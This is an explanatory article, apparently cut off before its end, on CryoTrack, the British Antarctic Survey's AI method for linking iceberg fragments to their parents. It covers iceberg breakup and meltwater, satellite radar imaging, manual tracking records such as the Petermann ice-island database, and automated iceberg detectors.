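# The British Antarctic Survey's AI tool for tracking icebergs as they break apart

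## Icebergs, their meltwater, and why fragments matter

CryoTrack is a computer method that follows individual icebergs through successive satellite images and links each fragment to the iceberg it broke from. The British Antarctic Survey, the United Kingdom's polar research institute, announced it on 5 February 2026 as a way to fill a "major blind spot" in climate prediction, according to AFP's *AI to track icebergs adrift at sea in boon for science* (2026). Evans, Lowe and colleagues had described the method two weeks earlier in *Icebergs, jigsaw puzzles, and genealogy* (2026), where they tested it on hand-drawn outlines of icebergs off north-west Greenland.

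### From calving to breakup

Icebergs form when ice breaks away from a glacier or from an ice shelf, the floating edge of an ice sheet, in a process called calving. Ice shelves and floating glacier tongues produce large, flat-topped tabular icebergs, usually called ice islands in the Arctic. A typical Antarctic tabular iceberg is 200 to 400 metres thick, mostly under water. The ice fell as snow on land, so it adds fresh water to the salty sea when it melts.

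Currents and wind then carry the iceberg away. In the drift equation used in *Modeling the breakup of tabular icebergs* (England, Wagner and Eisenman, 2020), a large tabular iceberg moves with the current, while a small one also picks up about 2% of the wind's speed. A large iceberg and a small piece of it can therefore drift apart soon after they separate. Some icebergs run aground on the sea floor and stay there for days to decades, as the Australian Antarctic Program Partnership's *Picket fence effect* (2026) describes. The iceberg A-23A was still shedding large pieces in 2025, about 2,400 kilometres north of where it had calved almost 40 years earlier, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Antarctic Iceberg Downsizes*.

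A drifting iceberg shrinks in several ways at once. Waves erode it at the waterline, seawater melts its sides, and the current flowing past melts its base, which on a wide tabular iceberg has a much larger area than the sides. The iceberg also breaks into two or more pieces, a process called fragmentation. The original iceberg is called the parent, and each piece is called a child.

Icebergs can break when they collide with islands or ice shelves, when ocean swell flexes them, or when meltwater collects on the surface and forces cracks open. England and colleagues concentrate on the "footloose" mechanism, a slower process that works at the edges. Warm surface water and waves first cut a notch at the waterline. When the notch is deep enough, the overhanging ice collapses and leaves an underwater ledge, or foot. The foot's buoyancy pushes it upwards, which bends the edge of the iceberg. Once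 the foot is long enough, the bending stress snaps off a strip of the iceberg, and the cycle starts again on the fresh face. For ice 200 to 400 metres thick, the strips should in theory be about 320 to 550 metres wide.

### What the fresh water does to the sea

Salt makes seawater denser, so fresh meltwater tends to rise and settle near the surface. This layering, called stratification, controls how easily heat, carbon and nutrients pass between the surface and the deep ocean.

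Lucas, Brearley and colleagues (2025), in *Giant iceberg meltwater increases upper-ocean stratification and vertical mixing*, measured these effects beside the giant iceberg A-68A near the island of South Georgia in early 2021. They used an underwater glider, an uncrewed vehicle that dives and climbs while its sensors record temperature, salinity and chlorophyll. In summer the sea there has a mixed surface layer, then a cold layer left over from winter at around 125 metres, then warmer water rich in nutrients. The cold layer normally keeps the deep nutrients from rising. Close to the iceberg, the glider found a thin cap of cold, fresh water, which strengthened the layering near the surface. Lower down, melting at the iceberg's base, about 140 metres deep, weakened the layering by drawing up water from about 240 metres and wearing away the winter layer.

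Chlorophyll, a sign of microscopic algae, was low right beside the ice and higher about 17 kilometres away, where the iceberg had passed some 36 hours earlier. That fits the idea that an iceberg first dilutes the algae and then feeds them. But blooms around South Georgia vary so much in time and place that Lucas and colleagues could not be certain the iceberg caused the pattern.

Evidence at larger scales comes mainly from models. In the simulation in *Antarctic icebergs melt over the Southern Ocean* (Merino, Le Sommer and colleagues, 2016), iceberg melt raised the yearly average volume of sea ice by about 10% and cooled the surface over most of the Southern Ocean. *Iceberg Grounding Enhances the Release of Freshwater on the Antarctic Continental Shelf* (Olivé Abelló, 2025) cites projections in which more iceberg melt delays the warming of the southern atmosphere but also traps heat below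 the ocean surface, where it melts the ice shelves faster.

Where meltwater enters the sea matters as much as how much enters. England and colleagues note that a large input over the continental shelf could limit the formation of Antarctic Bottom Water, the cold, dense water that sinks near the continent and spreads along the ocean floor. Fresh water released in the open ocean may instead affect the current that circles Antarctica. For example, iceberg A-68A calved from the Larsen C ice shelf in 2017, crossed the Scotia Sea, and released about 152 billion tonnes of fresh water (give or take 61 billion) within 300 kilometres of South Georgia, 27 times what the island itself releases in a year.

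### How much of the ice passes through fragments

Icebergs account for roughly half of the fresh water that leaves the Antarctic and Greenland ice sheets, a figure that Evans and colleagues take from studies published between 2012 and 2024. In Antarctica, most of the rest is meltwater from the undersides of the ice shelves. *Antarctic icebergs distributions 1992–2014* (Tournadre, Bouhier and colleagues, 2016) gives two estimates from 2013. In the first, calving is 1,265 billion tonnes a year and ice-shelf melt is 1,500 billion, so the icebergs' share is 46%. In the second, the figures are 1,321 and 1,454 billion, and the share is 48%. *A six-year circum-Antarctic icebergs dataset (2018–2023)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still gives about half, but it cites the 2013 work rather than a new measurement. The share depends on the years counted, since the largest icebergs calve rarely and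 irregularly.

Fragments matter because breaking into small icebergs accounted for 80% of the ice that large Antarctic icebergs lost from 2002 to 2012, while melting from below accounted for only 18%. These figures come from *Large icebergs characteristics from altimeter waveforms analysis* (2015), in which Tournadre, Bouhier and colleagues used the icebergs' known tracks to find when a satellite altimeter, a radar that measures height, had passed over one. They calculated the ice's thickness from its height above the water, then combined thickness and size to get its volume.

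This result describes large Antarctic icebergs, so it may not apply to Greenland. The decade was also unusual. A burst of calving between 1997 and 2002 had added a large amount of ice to the Southern Ocean, and the large icebergs were losing ice twice as fast as new calving replaced it. England and colleagues found a similar split when they simulated icebergs of about 300 square kilometres: melting caused around 10% of the decay, and the breaking off of child icebergs caused around 90%. This is only partly independent support, because they tuned the breakup rate to match observed icebergs.

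Newer work has counted breakups but has not replaced the 80% figure. *Fragmentation patterns of Antarctic icebergs in sea ice* (2025) lists 407 fragmentation events near the Antarctic coast between August and October 2019, in icebergs from 0.01 to about 5,600 square kilometres. According to the paper, nobody had quantified fragmentation around the whole continent before.

Fragmentation moves ice from a few large icebergs into many small ones, which then melt elsewhere. The breakup itself adds no fresh water to the sea. England and colleagues compare the large icebergs to conveyor belts because their paths determine where the fragments start, and the fragments release most of the meltwater.

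In 2016, Tournadre and colleagues assembled 23 years of altimeter records of icebergs smaller than 8 square kilometres. About 59% of the ice in these small icebergs lay more than 500 kilometres from the nearest large one, but Tournadre and colleagues concluded that most of them had still come from large icebergs. Direct calving should produce at most about 110 billion tonnes of such small icebergs a year, yet in most summers the altimeters measured between 200 and 700 billion tonnes afloat. The breakup of larger icebergs is the most likely source of the difference. This comparison is rough, since small icebergs that last more than a year would narrow the gap, but it is supported by the fact that the volume of small icebergs rose and fell with the volume of large ones, with a correlation of 0.66. For small icebergs far from any large one, the correlation was weaker and peaked after a delay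 of 12 months, which suggests that sea ice had trapped some of the fragments and released them later.

A small iceberg in the open ocean may be a thousand kilometres from the parent iceberg it broke off a year earlier, and its position does not show which iceberg that was.

### Many small icebergs, few large ones

Iceberg sizes follow a power law, which means that the number of icebergs falls by a constant factor each time their area rises by a constant factor. In the fit by Tournadre and colleagues, the number *n* of icebergs at a given area *A* varies as

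*n*(*A*) ∝ *A*^(−1.52)

Experiments and theory give an exponent near −1.5 for brittle objects that shatter. With this exponent, each class of icebergs ten times larger than the last has about a third as many icebergs but about three times as much total area.

Suppose a stretch of ocean holds 100 icebergs of 0.3 square kilometres, 32 of 3 square kilometres and 10 of 30 square kilometres. The 100 smallest make up 70% of the icebergs but only 7% of the area, while the 10 largest hold 70% of the area. If one of the largest breaks up completely into pieces of 0.3 square kilometres, the number of small icebergs doubles to 200, but the total area of ice stays the same.

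The real Antarctic distribution is more lopsided still, because it spans five such classes:

| Area of iceberg (km²) | Share of icebergs | Share of total area |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 77% | 0.9% |
| 1–10 | 17% | 2.5% |
| 10–100 | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 100–1,000 | 1.5% | 22.2% |
| 1,000–10,000 | 0.4% | 67.1% |

These shares are calculated from the fitted law. Tournadre and colleagues had no data for icebergs between 8 and 200 square kilometres and joined two separate sets of measurements across the gap. Chen and colleagues counted icebergs directly each October from 2018 to 2023 and found a distribution with the same general shape. They counted between 34,825 and 51,420 icebergs a year, of which more than 85% were smaller than 1 square kilometre.

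Near the coast, small icebergs can hold most of the ice as well as outnumbering large ones. *Grounded icebergs around Antarctica* (Jiao et al., 2026) maps 39,619 stationary icebergs on the continental shelf, either aground or held fast by sea ice. Those under 1 square kilometre made up 92.6% of the number and 53.9% of the area.

At first, most of the ice is in a few giant icebergs, which a person can track by eye. As they break up, the same ice is spread across thousands of pieces, which are too many to track by eye and often too small for coarse satellite sensors to detect.

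### Radar images and the gaps between them

Cloud and the polar night hide icebergs from ordinary cameras for much of the year. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works in both conditions because the satellite sends out its own microwave pulses, which pass through cloud and don't depend on sunlight, and records their echoes from the surface. By combining echoes from many points along its orbit, it produces an image as sharp as one from a much longer antenna. Calm water looks dark because it reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite, while an iceberg usually reflects more of it back and looks bright.

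The contrast changes with the season and the iceberg's surroundings. Chen and colleagues used images from October, when icebergs stand out best from the sea ice attached to the coast. The images came from the European Sentinel-1 satellites and had a resolution of 40 metres, so the smallest icebergs they recorded, about 200 metres long, were five pixels across. They checked four areas against sharper images and found they had missed between 3% and 15% of the icebergs, nearly all of them small.

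SAR coverage also has gaps in time. A satellite images one strip of ocean at a pass and may not return to it for days. The Canadian and European radar images behind CryoTrack's test data were meant to cover each place once every two weeks. At a typical Antarctic drift speed of 5 kilometres a day, an iceberg travels 70 kilometres in that time, and Evans and colleagues note that some move hundreds of kilometres between sightings. An iceberg missing from the record on a given date may have melted or broken up, or the satellite may not have imaged the area it was in.

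Drift can cause double counting even within a single map. Chen and colleagues had to build theirs from images taken on different days, so an iceberg that moved from one strip to the next could appear twice. They estimated that about 3% of the icebergs in their 2021 count might be such duplicates.

### Detection and tracking

Reconstructing an iceberg's history from such images involves two tasks, detection and tracking. Detection means finding the icebergs in an image and outlining each one. Tracking means deciding which outlines in successive images belong to the same iceberg, or to a parent iceberg and its fragments.

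Suppose one image shows two icebergs and another, taken two weeks later, shows three. Detection outlines the icebergs in each image, but tracking is needed to determine whether one of the first two split, a new one drifted in, or both left and three others replaced them. The yearly maps by Chen and colleagues use detection alone. They show how many icebergs there were each October, but they do not connect an iceberg in one year's map with its remains in the next.

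Detecting icebergs and tracking their fragments are separate tasks, and progress on one does not carry over to the other. According to the University of Leeds' *AI can map the outline and area of giant icebergs*, a trained AI system can outline a giant iceberg in a hundredth of a second, while a person may need several minutes. Even perfect outlines, though, would not show which iceberg each fragment came from. Detection errors do affect tracking. If detection misses a fragment, no tracker can link it to its parent, and if detection merges two neighbouring icebergs into one, the tracker receives the wrong outline.

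CryoTrack tracks icebergs but does not detect them. The only information it uses about the ice is iceberg outlines, which can come from a person or any detection program. Evans and colleagues tested it on outlines that an expert had drawn by hand, so their accuracy figures measure how well it links carefully outlined icebergs and do not include the mistakes an automatic detector would add.

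## Tracking icebergs by hand, from the 1970s to 2018

Long before CryoTrack, people linked icebergs to their fragments by eye. American analysts have done this in the Antarctic since the 1970s, but only for the largest icebergs. A Canadian team did it for much smaller ones off Greenland, and its hand-drawn outlines later became CryoTrack's test data.

### Names that record a family

The National Ice Center, which the US Navy, the Coast Guard and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration run jointly, has tracked Antarctic icebergs since 1978. Its analysts search radar, visible and infrared satellite images and update the positions every week. Originally, they tracked only icebergs at least 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres) long.

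According to the U.S. National Ice Center's *Antarctic Iceberg Naming and Tracking Information*, the first letter of an iceberg's name gives the quarter of the Antarctic where analysts first saw it. Sector A runs from 0° to 90°W and includes most of the Weddell Sea, B runs from 90°W to 180°, C from 180° to 90°E, and D from 90°E back to 0°. The number gives the order in which the center began tracking icebergs in that sector, so C-19 was the nineteenth in sector C. When a named iceberg breaks, each large fragment takes its name plus the next unused letter, so C-19D is the fourth iceberg to have calved from C-19.

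These suffixes record part of an iceberg's family tree. In July 2025, B-22H and B-22I calved from B-22F (Doris, 2025, *Icebergs B-22H and B-22I Have Calved From B-22F*). By the end of August, B-22J had calved from B-22H, according to the U.S. National Ice Center's *Iceberg B-22J Has Calved From B-22H*. B-22J therefore descends from B-22 through B-22F and then B-22H, but its name gives only the root, B-22, and its place in the order of naming. A reader needs the announcements to find the generations in between.

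The tree doesn't include pieces too small to name. The center has now widened its rule to include icebergs with an area of at least 20 square nautical miles (68.6 square kilometres), whatever their length. B-22J, at 9 nautical miles by 5, was too short for the old rule but large enough for the new one. The list still leaves out nearly all icebergs, and as the named ones break up, more of their ice ends up in unnamed pieces.

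### Daily positions from a coarse radar

The National Ice Center's weekly positions leave gaps, which clouds or the polar night can lengthen. Brigham Young University (BYU) in Utah fills many of them with data from scatterometers, satellite radars that measure how strongly the surface reflects microwaves. *A Comprehensive Database for Antarctic Iceberg Tracking Using Scatterometer Data* (Budge and Long, 2018) merged BYU's daily positions with the center's weekly ones. The earliest measurements come from the Seasat satellite in 1978, but most date from 1992 onwards.

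An iceberg usually looks bright in scatterometer images because its many layers of snow and ice scatter the microwaves back. Software combines a day's satellite passes into a single image, but here too a person does the tracking, picking out the bright patches and comparing them with earlier positions and with the center's list. A computer interpolates positions for missing days, but only across gaps of up to two weeks.

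The method works in darkness and through cloud. Its main limit is resolution. Each pixel is between 2.2 and 8.9 kilometres wide, depending on the satellite, and a position is accurate to one pixel at best. In images from QuikSCAT, the satellite that first made daily coverage possible in 1999, a pixel covers 3.4 to 5.3 square kilometres, so an iceberg of 1 square kilometre fills less than a third of a pixel. BYU aims to include icebergs more than 5 kilometres long, which is a lower limit than the National Ice Center's but far above the size of most fragments.

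Weather also affects the contrast. Wind roughens the sea and makes it brighter, while summer melting darkens the top of the iceberg, so the two can look alike. Icebergs close together may appear as one patch, which is a particular problem just after a breakup, when the parent and its children are still side by side.

Budge and Long added an automatic estimate of each iceberg's area. They compared 15,000 of these estimates with the National Ice Center's figures, and more than 80% differed by less than 20%. The errors were larger for small icebergs, because one misjudged pixel makes up more of their area. A sudden drop in area can reveal that an iceberg has broken, but it does not show where the pieces went. BYU's *Current Antarctic large iceberg positions derived from ASCAT and OSCAT-2* explains that the university sometimes adds a number to the parent's name to identify fragments that the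 center does not track separately. This links a few more fragments to their parents, but only those large enough for the radar to detect.

### Two giants: A-23A and A-68A

The iceberg A-23A broke away from the Filchner Ice Shelf in 1986, according to National Geographic's *The extraordinary life and quiet death of the world's largest iceberg* (2026). It covered 4,170 square kilometres and soon ran aground in the Weddell Sea, where it stayed until about 2020.

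*世界最大冰山崩解“銷号” 中國風雲氣象衛星監測有“絕招”* (2026), a Chinese news report from 华侨网, describes how Chinese weather satellites tracked the iceberg A-23A in its last years. A-23A began to drift faster at the end of 2022. An ocean eddy trapped it from March to December 2024, and from March to May 2025 it was aground again, on the continental shelf south-west of South Georgia. It then drifted free and began to shed large pieces. One of them, A-23I, appears beside A-23A in a satellite image of 11 September 2025, published in the U.S. National Ice Center's *Iceberg A-23I Has Calved from Iceberg A-23A in the northern Weddell Sea*.

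That month A-23A broke up catastrophically. Three more breakups between February and April 2026 left a main piece of 35.2 square kilometres. This was about half the minimum area for a named iceberg, so A-23A came off the list. *地球越来越热？* (韩, 2026) gives its last position as 48.5°S, 30.5°W, in the open South Atlantic. At the end of June, National Geographic reported that the remnants were dwindling and might already be gone.

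Researchers also measured how A-68A lost its ice. The iceberg covered 5,719 square kilometres when it calved in July 2017, making it the sixth largest on record, according to *Mega iceberg released 152 billion tonnes of fresh water into ocean* (2022), a summary from the UK's Centre for Polar Observation and Modelling (CPOM). It came close to South Georgia around Christmas 2020 and disintegrated in January 2021.

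In *Observing the disintegration of the A68A iceberg from space*, Braakmann-Folgmann, Shepherd and colleagues measured the iceberg's area from satellite images and its thickness from altimeters. Its average thickness fell from 235 to 168 metres. In three and a half years it lost 802 billion tonnes of ice, of which 254 billion, or 32%, melted from its base. Near South Georgia, it released 152 billion tonnes of fresh water into the sea within 96 days. In a 2022 conference abstract on the same work, the team reported that melting was fastest in the northern Scotia Sea, where it reached 7.2 metres a month.

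The iceberg lost the other 548 billion tonnes as its area shrank, mostly as pieces that broke off and melted along their own tracks. Melting from below accounted for a larger share of A-68A's ice loss than the 18% that Tournadre and colleagues found for large Antarctic icebergs in general. Even so, A-68A's track does not show where about two-thirds of the lost ice ended up.

### The ice islands of Petermann Glacier

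Petermann Glacier in north-west Greenland drains about 4% of the surface of the Greenland Ice Sheet and ends in a floating tongue. It has usually calved a large ice island every five to ten years, but it calved three between 2008 and 2012. The two largest calvings, in 2010 and 2012, shortened the tongue by 44 kilometres, according to Icy Seas' *Petermann Glacier Ice Islands*.

The ice islands drifted south through Nares Strait, between Greenland and Ellesmere Island, then along Baffin Island towards Newfoundland, where they could threaten ships and oil platforms. The Canadian Ice Service already had a large archive of radar images of these waters, collected to monitor sea ice. *The Canadian Ice Island Drift, Deterioration and Detection (CI2D3) Database* (Crawford, Crocker and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers at Carleton University in Ottawa worked with the service to turn the archive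 into a record of individual ice islands.

The database holds 25,364 outlines. About 70% of them show ice from Petermann Glacier, according to the counts in its manual, Crawford, Desjardins and colleagues (2018), *Canadian Ice Island Drift, Deterioration and Detection (CI2D3) Database Documentation*:

| Year of calving | Total area calved (km²) | Outlines | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 36.7 | 332 | July 2008 to July 2009 |
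| 2010 | 301.8 | 9,658 | August 2010 to December 2013 |
| 2011 | 4.4 | 502 | August 2011 to October 2012 |
| 2012 | 150.4 | 7,263 | July 2012 to December 2013 |
| 2013 | 0.9 | 30 | August 2013 |

Nobody had reported the two small calvings of 2011 before. Most of the remaining outlines show ice islands from three glaciers farther north, Ryder, Steensby and C.H. Ostenfeld. The analysts followed these less closely, and mainly to avoid confusing them with the Petermann ice.

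An iceberg's outline shows its area but not its thickness, so it is a poor guide to the amount of ice. The main ice island of 2012 had less than half the area of the 2010 one, but it was 182 metres thick, compared with 76, so the two calvings each released just over 20 billion tonnes.

Rabie (2026) reported in *A Massive Iceberg Broke off Greenland* that the glacier calved again on 4 August 2026, losing a 76-square-kilometre ice island, its largest loss in more than a decade. The database ends in 2013, so it does not include this event.

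### How analysts drew the outlines and chose the parents

Nearly all the images came from the Canadian satellites RADARSAT-1 and RADARSAT-2, with 129 more from the European satellite Envisat. The analysts outlined ice islands in more than 4,300 images and searched many others without finding any. Most of the images had a resolution of 100 metres, at which an ice island of 0.25 square kilometres is about five pixels across. The analysts could stop following an ice island once it shrank to that size, but they followed many that were smaller, at times down to about 0.1 square kilometres, or three pixels across.

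The team met its target of at least one outline every two weeks for the vast majority of the Petermann ice islands, although sea ice sometimes hid them and suitable images were not always available. In winter, the team checked the ice trapped in the more northerly fjords only once a month.

One analyst normally tracked all the ice from a single calving, working through the images in date order. The team had considered giving each analyst a region instead, but analysts could then have lost track of an ice island when it crossed from one region into another.

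The analyst drew an ice island from scratch only the first time it appeared. For the next image, the analyst copied the old outline, moved and turned it to fit the ice, and trimmed off any part that had clearly broken away. An iceberg's apparent edge shifts with the angle of the radar, so drawing a new outline each time would have made its area seem to grow and shrink. When five people outlined the same ice island in a test, their areas differed by 8.4% when they drew from scratch and by 6.2% when they copied and trimmed.

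About 98% of the outlines in the database are trimmed copies, so an ice island that has lost no visible ice can keep exactly the same outline from one image to the next. A detection program would draw it slightly differently each time. Because CryoTrack recognises icebergs by their shape, an unbroken iceberg is easier to follow in the database than it would be in practice.

To record lineage, the analysts gave each outline its own identifier and entered beside it the identifier of an earlier one. This was the ice island's own previous outline if it had only drifted, or its parent's last outline if it was a new fragment. According to Evans and colleagues, the analysts judged which parent a fragment came from by how close the pieces lay and whether their shapes, surface patterns and textures matched. They usually drew the following month's outlines before setting the links, because a fragment's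 later movements could help show where it had come from.

The National Ice Center had kept similar family records only for icebergs longer than about 19 kilometres. The Canadian database extended these records to pieces a few hundred metres across, but the work was slow, and the database became public in 2018, more than four years after its last images were taken.

### Following a lineage through its breakups

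When Evans and colleagues adapted the database for CryoTrack, they gave each iceberg a number that it keeps until it breaks into two or more pieces. Each piece, including the largest, then gets a new number and a record of its parent's number and of the original iceberg in its family. They illustrate the system with iceberg 1167, tracing its lineage through the largest fragment from each breakup. The full tree has more branches because the other fragments can break up too.

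*The Aftermath of Petermann Glacier Calving Events (2008–2012)* (Crawford, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) traces the simpler history of the main ice island of 2008. The island measured 30 square kilometres when it calved in July 2008, and it broke twice in Nares Strait that August. The analysts saw no further breakup until May 2009, although its area fell from 21.8 to 11.0 square kilometres in that time. It then broke up quickly, producing 15 small ice islands that spring. The last piece large enough to follow was at the mouth of Frobisher Bay, in south-eastern Baffin Island, in July 2009.

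Under CryoTrack's numbering, the main piece would get a new number at each of the August breakups and again in May. Over the winter it would keep the same number while losing half its area, because no child was recorded. A lineage therefore records only the breakups that left visible pieces, and can omit large losses of ice.

### What the fragments revealed

Crawford and colleagues used the 2010 and 2012 ice islands to study how fragment sizes changed over time and distance. They fitted seven mathematical distributions to samples taken about six months apart and from different stretches of the route south. A power law fitted every sample best, with an average exponent of −1.7. This means that if the ice islands are grouped into size classes, each ten times larger than the last, each class has about a fifth as many ice islands as the one before. In most samples, more than half of the ice islands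 were smaller than 1 square kilometre.

The exponent is close to the −1.5 found in the Antarctic, which suggests that ice breaks up in a similar way at both poles. In other studies, small icebergs far from their source followed a different distribution, a sign that melting had become more important than breaking. The Petermann ice showed no such change, so fracture seems to have remained important along the whole route.

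Crawford and colleagues also used the family links to estimate where the ice melted. For each breakup, they subtracted the children's total area from the parent's area and counted the missing ice as meltwater. They then used a model to estimate how much the ice had thinned, and added the water from that thinning.

The largest input was in Petermann Fjord, where meltwater entered at up to 2,000 cubic metres a second after the 2010 calving. Meltwater input was also concentrated wherever ice islands ran aground. One of them, a 59-square-kilometre piece of the 2010 ice island, sat on the seabed off Baffin Island for 15 months, and the flow around it reached about 400 cubic metres a second.

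Farther south, the extra flow peaked at 700 cubic metres a second in the Baffin Island Current and 900 in the Labrador Current. Researchers think it would take a sustained extra flow of about 7,000 cubic metres a second to slow the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north and cold, deep water south. Crawford and colleagues concluded that the ice islands could not cause such a slowdown on their own, although they add to the growing flow of fresh water from Greenland.

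The local figures are less certain than this conclusion. Ice that fell below the size limit counted as melted on the spot, although it may have drifted on for some time, so the estimate for the fjord is probably too high. Varying the assumed speed of the water flowing past the ice within a plausible range changed the estimated meltwater in some 50-kilometre squares by up to a third. The record of the 2012 ice is also incomplete, since 70% of its original area was still afloat when tracking ended.

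Crawford and Mueller (2023) later used the database in *Assessing Ice Island Drift Patterns, Ice Island Grounding Locations* to describe where the Petermann ice islands drifted and ran aground.

### Weaknesses of the database

The analyst used their own judgement to trace the lineages, and rated each link between a parent and child as very certain, fairly certain or uncertain. The team's error tests compared the areas that different people drew but not the parents they chose, so there is no measured error rate for the links. Some ice islands, called "orphans", had drifted unseen for so long that nobody could identify the iceberg they came from.

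The analysts could also compare the surface of a fragment with that of a possible parent, so some of the links that CryoTrack is meant to reproduce may depend on details that the outlines don't contain. The analysts drew the outlines by clicking from point to point, so even a large iceberg's outline typically has only a few hundred points, as Evans and colleagues told a referee.

Evans and colleagues found at least one link that the analysts had probably missed. Two outlines with almost identical shapes lay close together, and the team believes both show the same iceberg, but the database does not connect them. They think such gaps are rare. CryoTrack's scores measure agreement with the analysts, so a tracker that correctly makes a missing link gets a lower score.

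The database has a more serious gap at the start of the family tree. For an ice island that calved directly from a glacier, it gives a code for the glacier and the year, but no outline of the glacier's front before and after the calving. A person can see from the images which part of the front has gone, but CryoTrack has no outline to compare with a newly calved iceberg, so it may wrongly link that iceberg to another one nearby.

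## Finding and following icebergs by computer, 2005 to 2025

From 2005, researchers wrote programs to do some of what the Canadian analysts had done by hand. By 2025 a program could outline thousands of icebergs in a radar image, although sea ice and coastlines still caused mistakes. Other programs could follow an iceberg from one image to the next, but only while it kept roughly the same shape.

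### Why a brightness threshold is not enough

Icebergs usually look bright in radar images, so the simplest detector labels every pixel above a chosen brightness as iceberg. A fixed threshold rarely works for long because brightness also depends on the weather, the season and the angle of the radar beam. Many programs therefore set the threshold locally, using a method called constant false alarm rate (CFAR). The program compares a small window of pixels with a larger window around it and reports a detection only if the small window is much brighter. The operator chooses how often random variation in the background may cause a false alarm, and the program calculates the threshold from that.

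CFAR suits scattered icebergs in open water. In 2021, Karvonen and colleagues used a version of it in Arctic open water and found 92% of the icebergs, and 72% of their detections were correct. In 2019, Soldal and colleagues found only 8% to 22% of the icebergs in Arctic sea ice, and more than 90% of their detections were false. Evans, Faul and colleagues (2023) cite both results in *Unsupervised machine learning detection of iceberg populations within sea ice* and explain the difference. Sea ice is brighter than open water, so icebergs stand out less against it. Where icebergs crowd together, they brighten the background window and hide one another. An iceberg larger than the window can't stand out, and Antarctic icebergs vary in size by a factor of about a million.

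A brightness threshold cannot separate icebergs from a background that is equally bright. In *Quantifying Antarctic Icebergs and their Melting in the Ocean*, Silva (2006) measured this overlap in brightness in three images of the Weddell Sea from July 1992. A quarter of the background pixels, which were mostly sea ice, were brighter than the average brightness of the dimmest icebergs.

Wind and melting reduce the contrast here, as they do in scatterometer images. Icebergs are also hard to distinguish near the coast because ice shelves are made of the same ice. Programs often use a map of the coastline to exclude land and ice shelves, but the coastline changes whenever an iceberg calves. A new iceberg may then lie inside the excluded area, where the program can't find it.

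Barbat (2020), in *Distribuição de icebergs no oceano austral através de inteligência artificial*, shows how often each of these surfaces misled a more advanced detector. The detector found 28,607 icebergs in three radar maps of the Antarctic coast, from 1997, 2000 and 2008. Barbat's team also removed 616 false detections by eye. Of these, 364 were attached to the coast, 204 were ridges in the sea ice and 48 were patches of rough water.

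In *Computer-based identification and tracking of Antarctic icebergs in SAR images*, Silva and Bigg (2005) looked for edges in the three Weddell Sea images instead of using a brightness threshold. Radar images are grainy, especially in bright areas, so subtracting the brightness of one pixel from that of its neighbour produces many false edges there. Their program instead used the ratio between the average brightness on either side of each pixel. It then treated the edges as ridges in a landscape, made each enclosed basin a separate object, and kept the objects that were bright and compact enough to be icebergs.

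The operator still had a lot of work to do. By Silva's counts, the program correctly outlined 104 of the 172 icebergs that a person had marked in the three images. It also produced 255 false alarms, which someone had to delete.

### The British Antarctic Survey's detector

In 2023, Ben Evans, who later led the CryoTrack paper, and colleagues published an iceberg detector that needs no operator. They developed it for the Amundsen Sea in West Antarctica, where icebergs crowd together among sea ice and open water in front of the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers. The detector is unsupervised, meaning that it learns without labelled examples. It sorts the pixels of each image into groups separately, so it does not depend on icebergs looking the same from one date to the next.

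The images come from the Sentinel-1 satellites, which send out horizontally polarised waves and record the echo in two channels, one horizontal and one vertical. Together the channels separate ice from water better than either alone. The program corrects for the way an image darkens with distance from the satellite, then combines the channels into one value per pixel, using the mix that varies most across the image.

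Next, the program takes every 1,024th pixel, or about 115,000 from a full image, and looks for groups among their values. A statistical model called a Dirichlet process mixture describes each group with a bell curve. The method is Bayesian, which means it starts with an assumption and revises it using the data. It first assumes that one bell curve explains all the pixels, with an even chance that another is needed. The program then adds curves where the existing ones fit poorly, up to five in total.

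The program then assigns every pixel to a group, but accepts only the assignments with the highest probability. It counts the brightest group as iceberg and repeats the process on the undecided pixels. Each round removes the pixels that are easy to classify, so the next can pick up finer differences. Even in an image with very few icebergs, iceberg pixels eventually make up a noticeable share of those left.

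The program would start to label sea ice as iceberg if the rounds continued for too long, so it uses shape to decide when to stop. After each round, it joins neighbouring iceberg pixels into objects, discards those of about 0.1 square kilometres or less, and calculates the solidity of the rest. If a rubber band were stretched around an object, its solidity would be the share of the enclosed area that the object fills. Icebergs have clean edges and high solidity, while bright patches of sea ice are ragged and have low solidity. When the number of ragged objects starts to rise, the program goes back to the previous round's result and stops.

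Because the process has a random element, the program runs 50 times on each image and records how often it labels each pixel as iceberg. It also uses solidity to choose the final cut-off. The method assumes every image contains at least one iceberg, so in an image with none it would label some sea ice as iceberg.

Evans and colleagues applied the detector to eight images taken between October 2019 and September 2020, and it found 29,739 icebergs. This total counts some icebergs more than once because the eight images cover the same area. The giant iceberg B-22A, for example, hardly moved all year and appears in every image. On average, the detector found 3,722 icebergs per image, with a combined area of 7,263 square kilometres.

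To measure the detector's accuracy, the team outlined 4,106 icebergs by hand in the central part of the eight images. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real icebergs that the detector finds. The F1 score combines the two, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the team compared | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 98.1% | 93.9% | 0.960 |
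| Whole icebergs | 69.8% | 78.3% | 0.729 |

The detector was much better at recognising ice than at dividing it into icebergs. B-22A has a rough surface, and the detector often split it into many small icebergs. In March 2020, it detected 55 icebergs inside a single hand-drawn outline. In three of the images, it merged a field of small icebergs in front of Thwaites Glacier into one giant iceberg. Precision for whole icebergs varied with the season, from 84% in November to 46% in April.

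Such errors hardly affect estimates of total ice area, but they matter a great deal for tracking. If an iceberg appears as one piece in the first image and 55 in the next, a tracker cannot distinguish the detector's mistake from a real breakup. Evans and colleagues proposed tracking as their next step, following lineages from calving through each fragmentation until the pieces became too small to detect.

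### A trained network, and detection in 2025

In the same year, Braakmann-Folgmann, Shepherd and colleagues took a supervised approach in *Mapping the extent of giant Antarctic icebergs with deep learning* (2023), training a program on examples that people had labelled. They used a U-Net, a type of neural network first developed for medical images. The first half of the network shrinks the image in stages to extract broad patterns, such as a bright area surrounded by a dark one. The second half builds a full-size map from these patterns, using links from the first half to restore fine detail. The map gives each pixel a probability of being iceberg. The program keeps the pixels above 0.5 and selects the largest connected patch.

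This network does a narrower job than the British Antarctic Survey's detector. It outlines one giant iceberg, whose approximate position is already known from the National Ice Center's list, and treats everything else as background, including the iceberg's fragments. It could therefore give a tracker the outline of the parent iceberg but not the outlines of the fragments.

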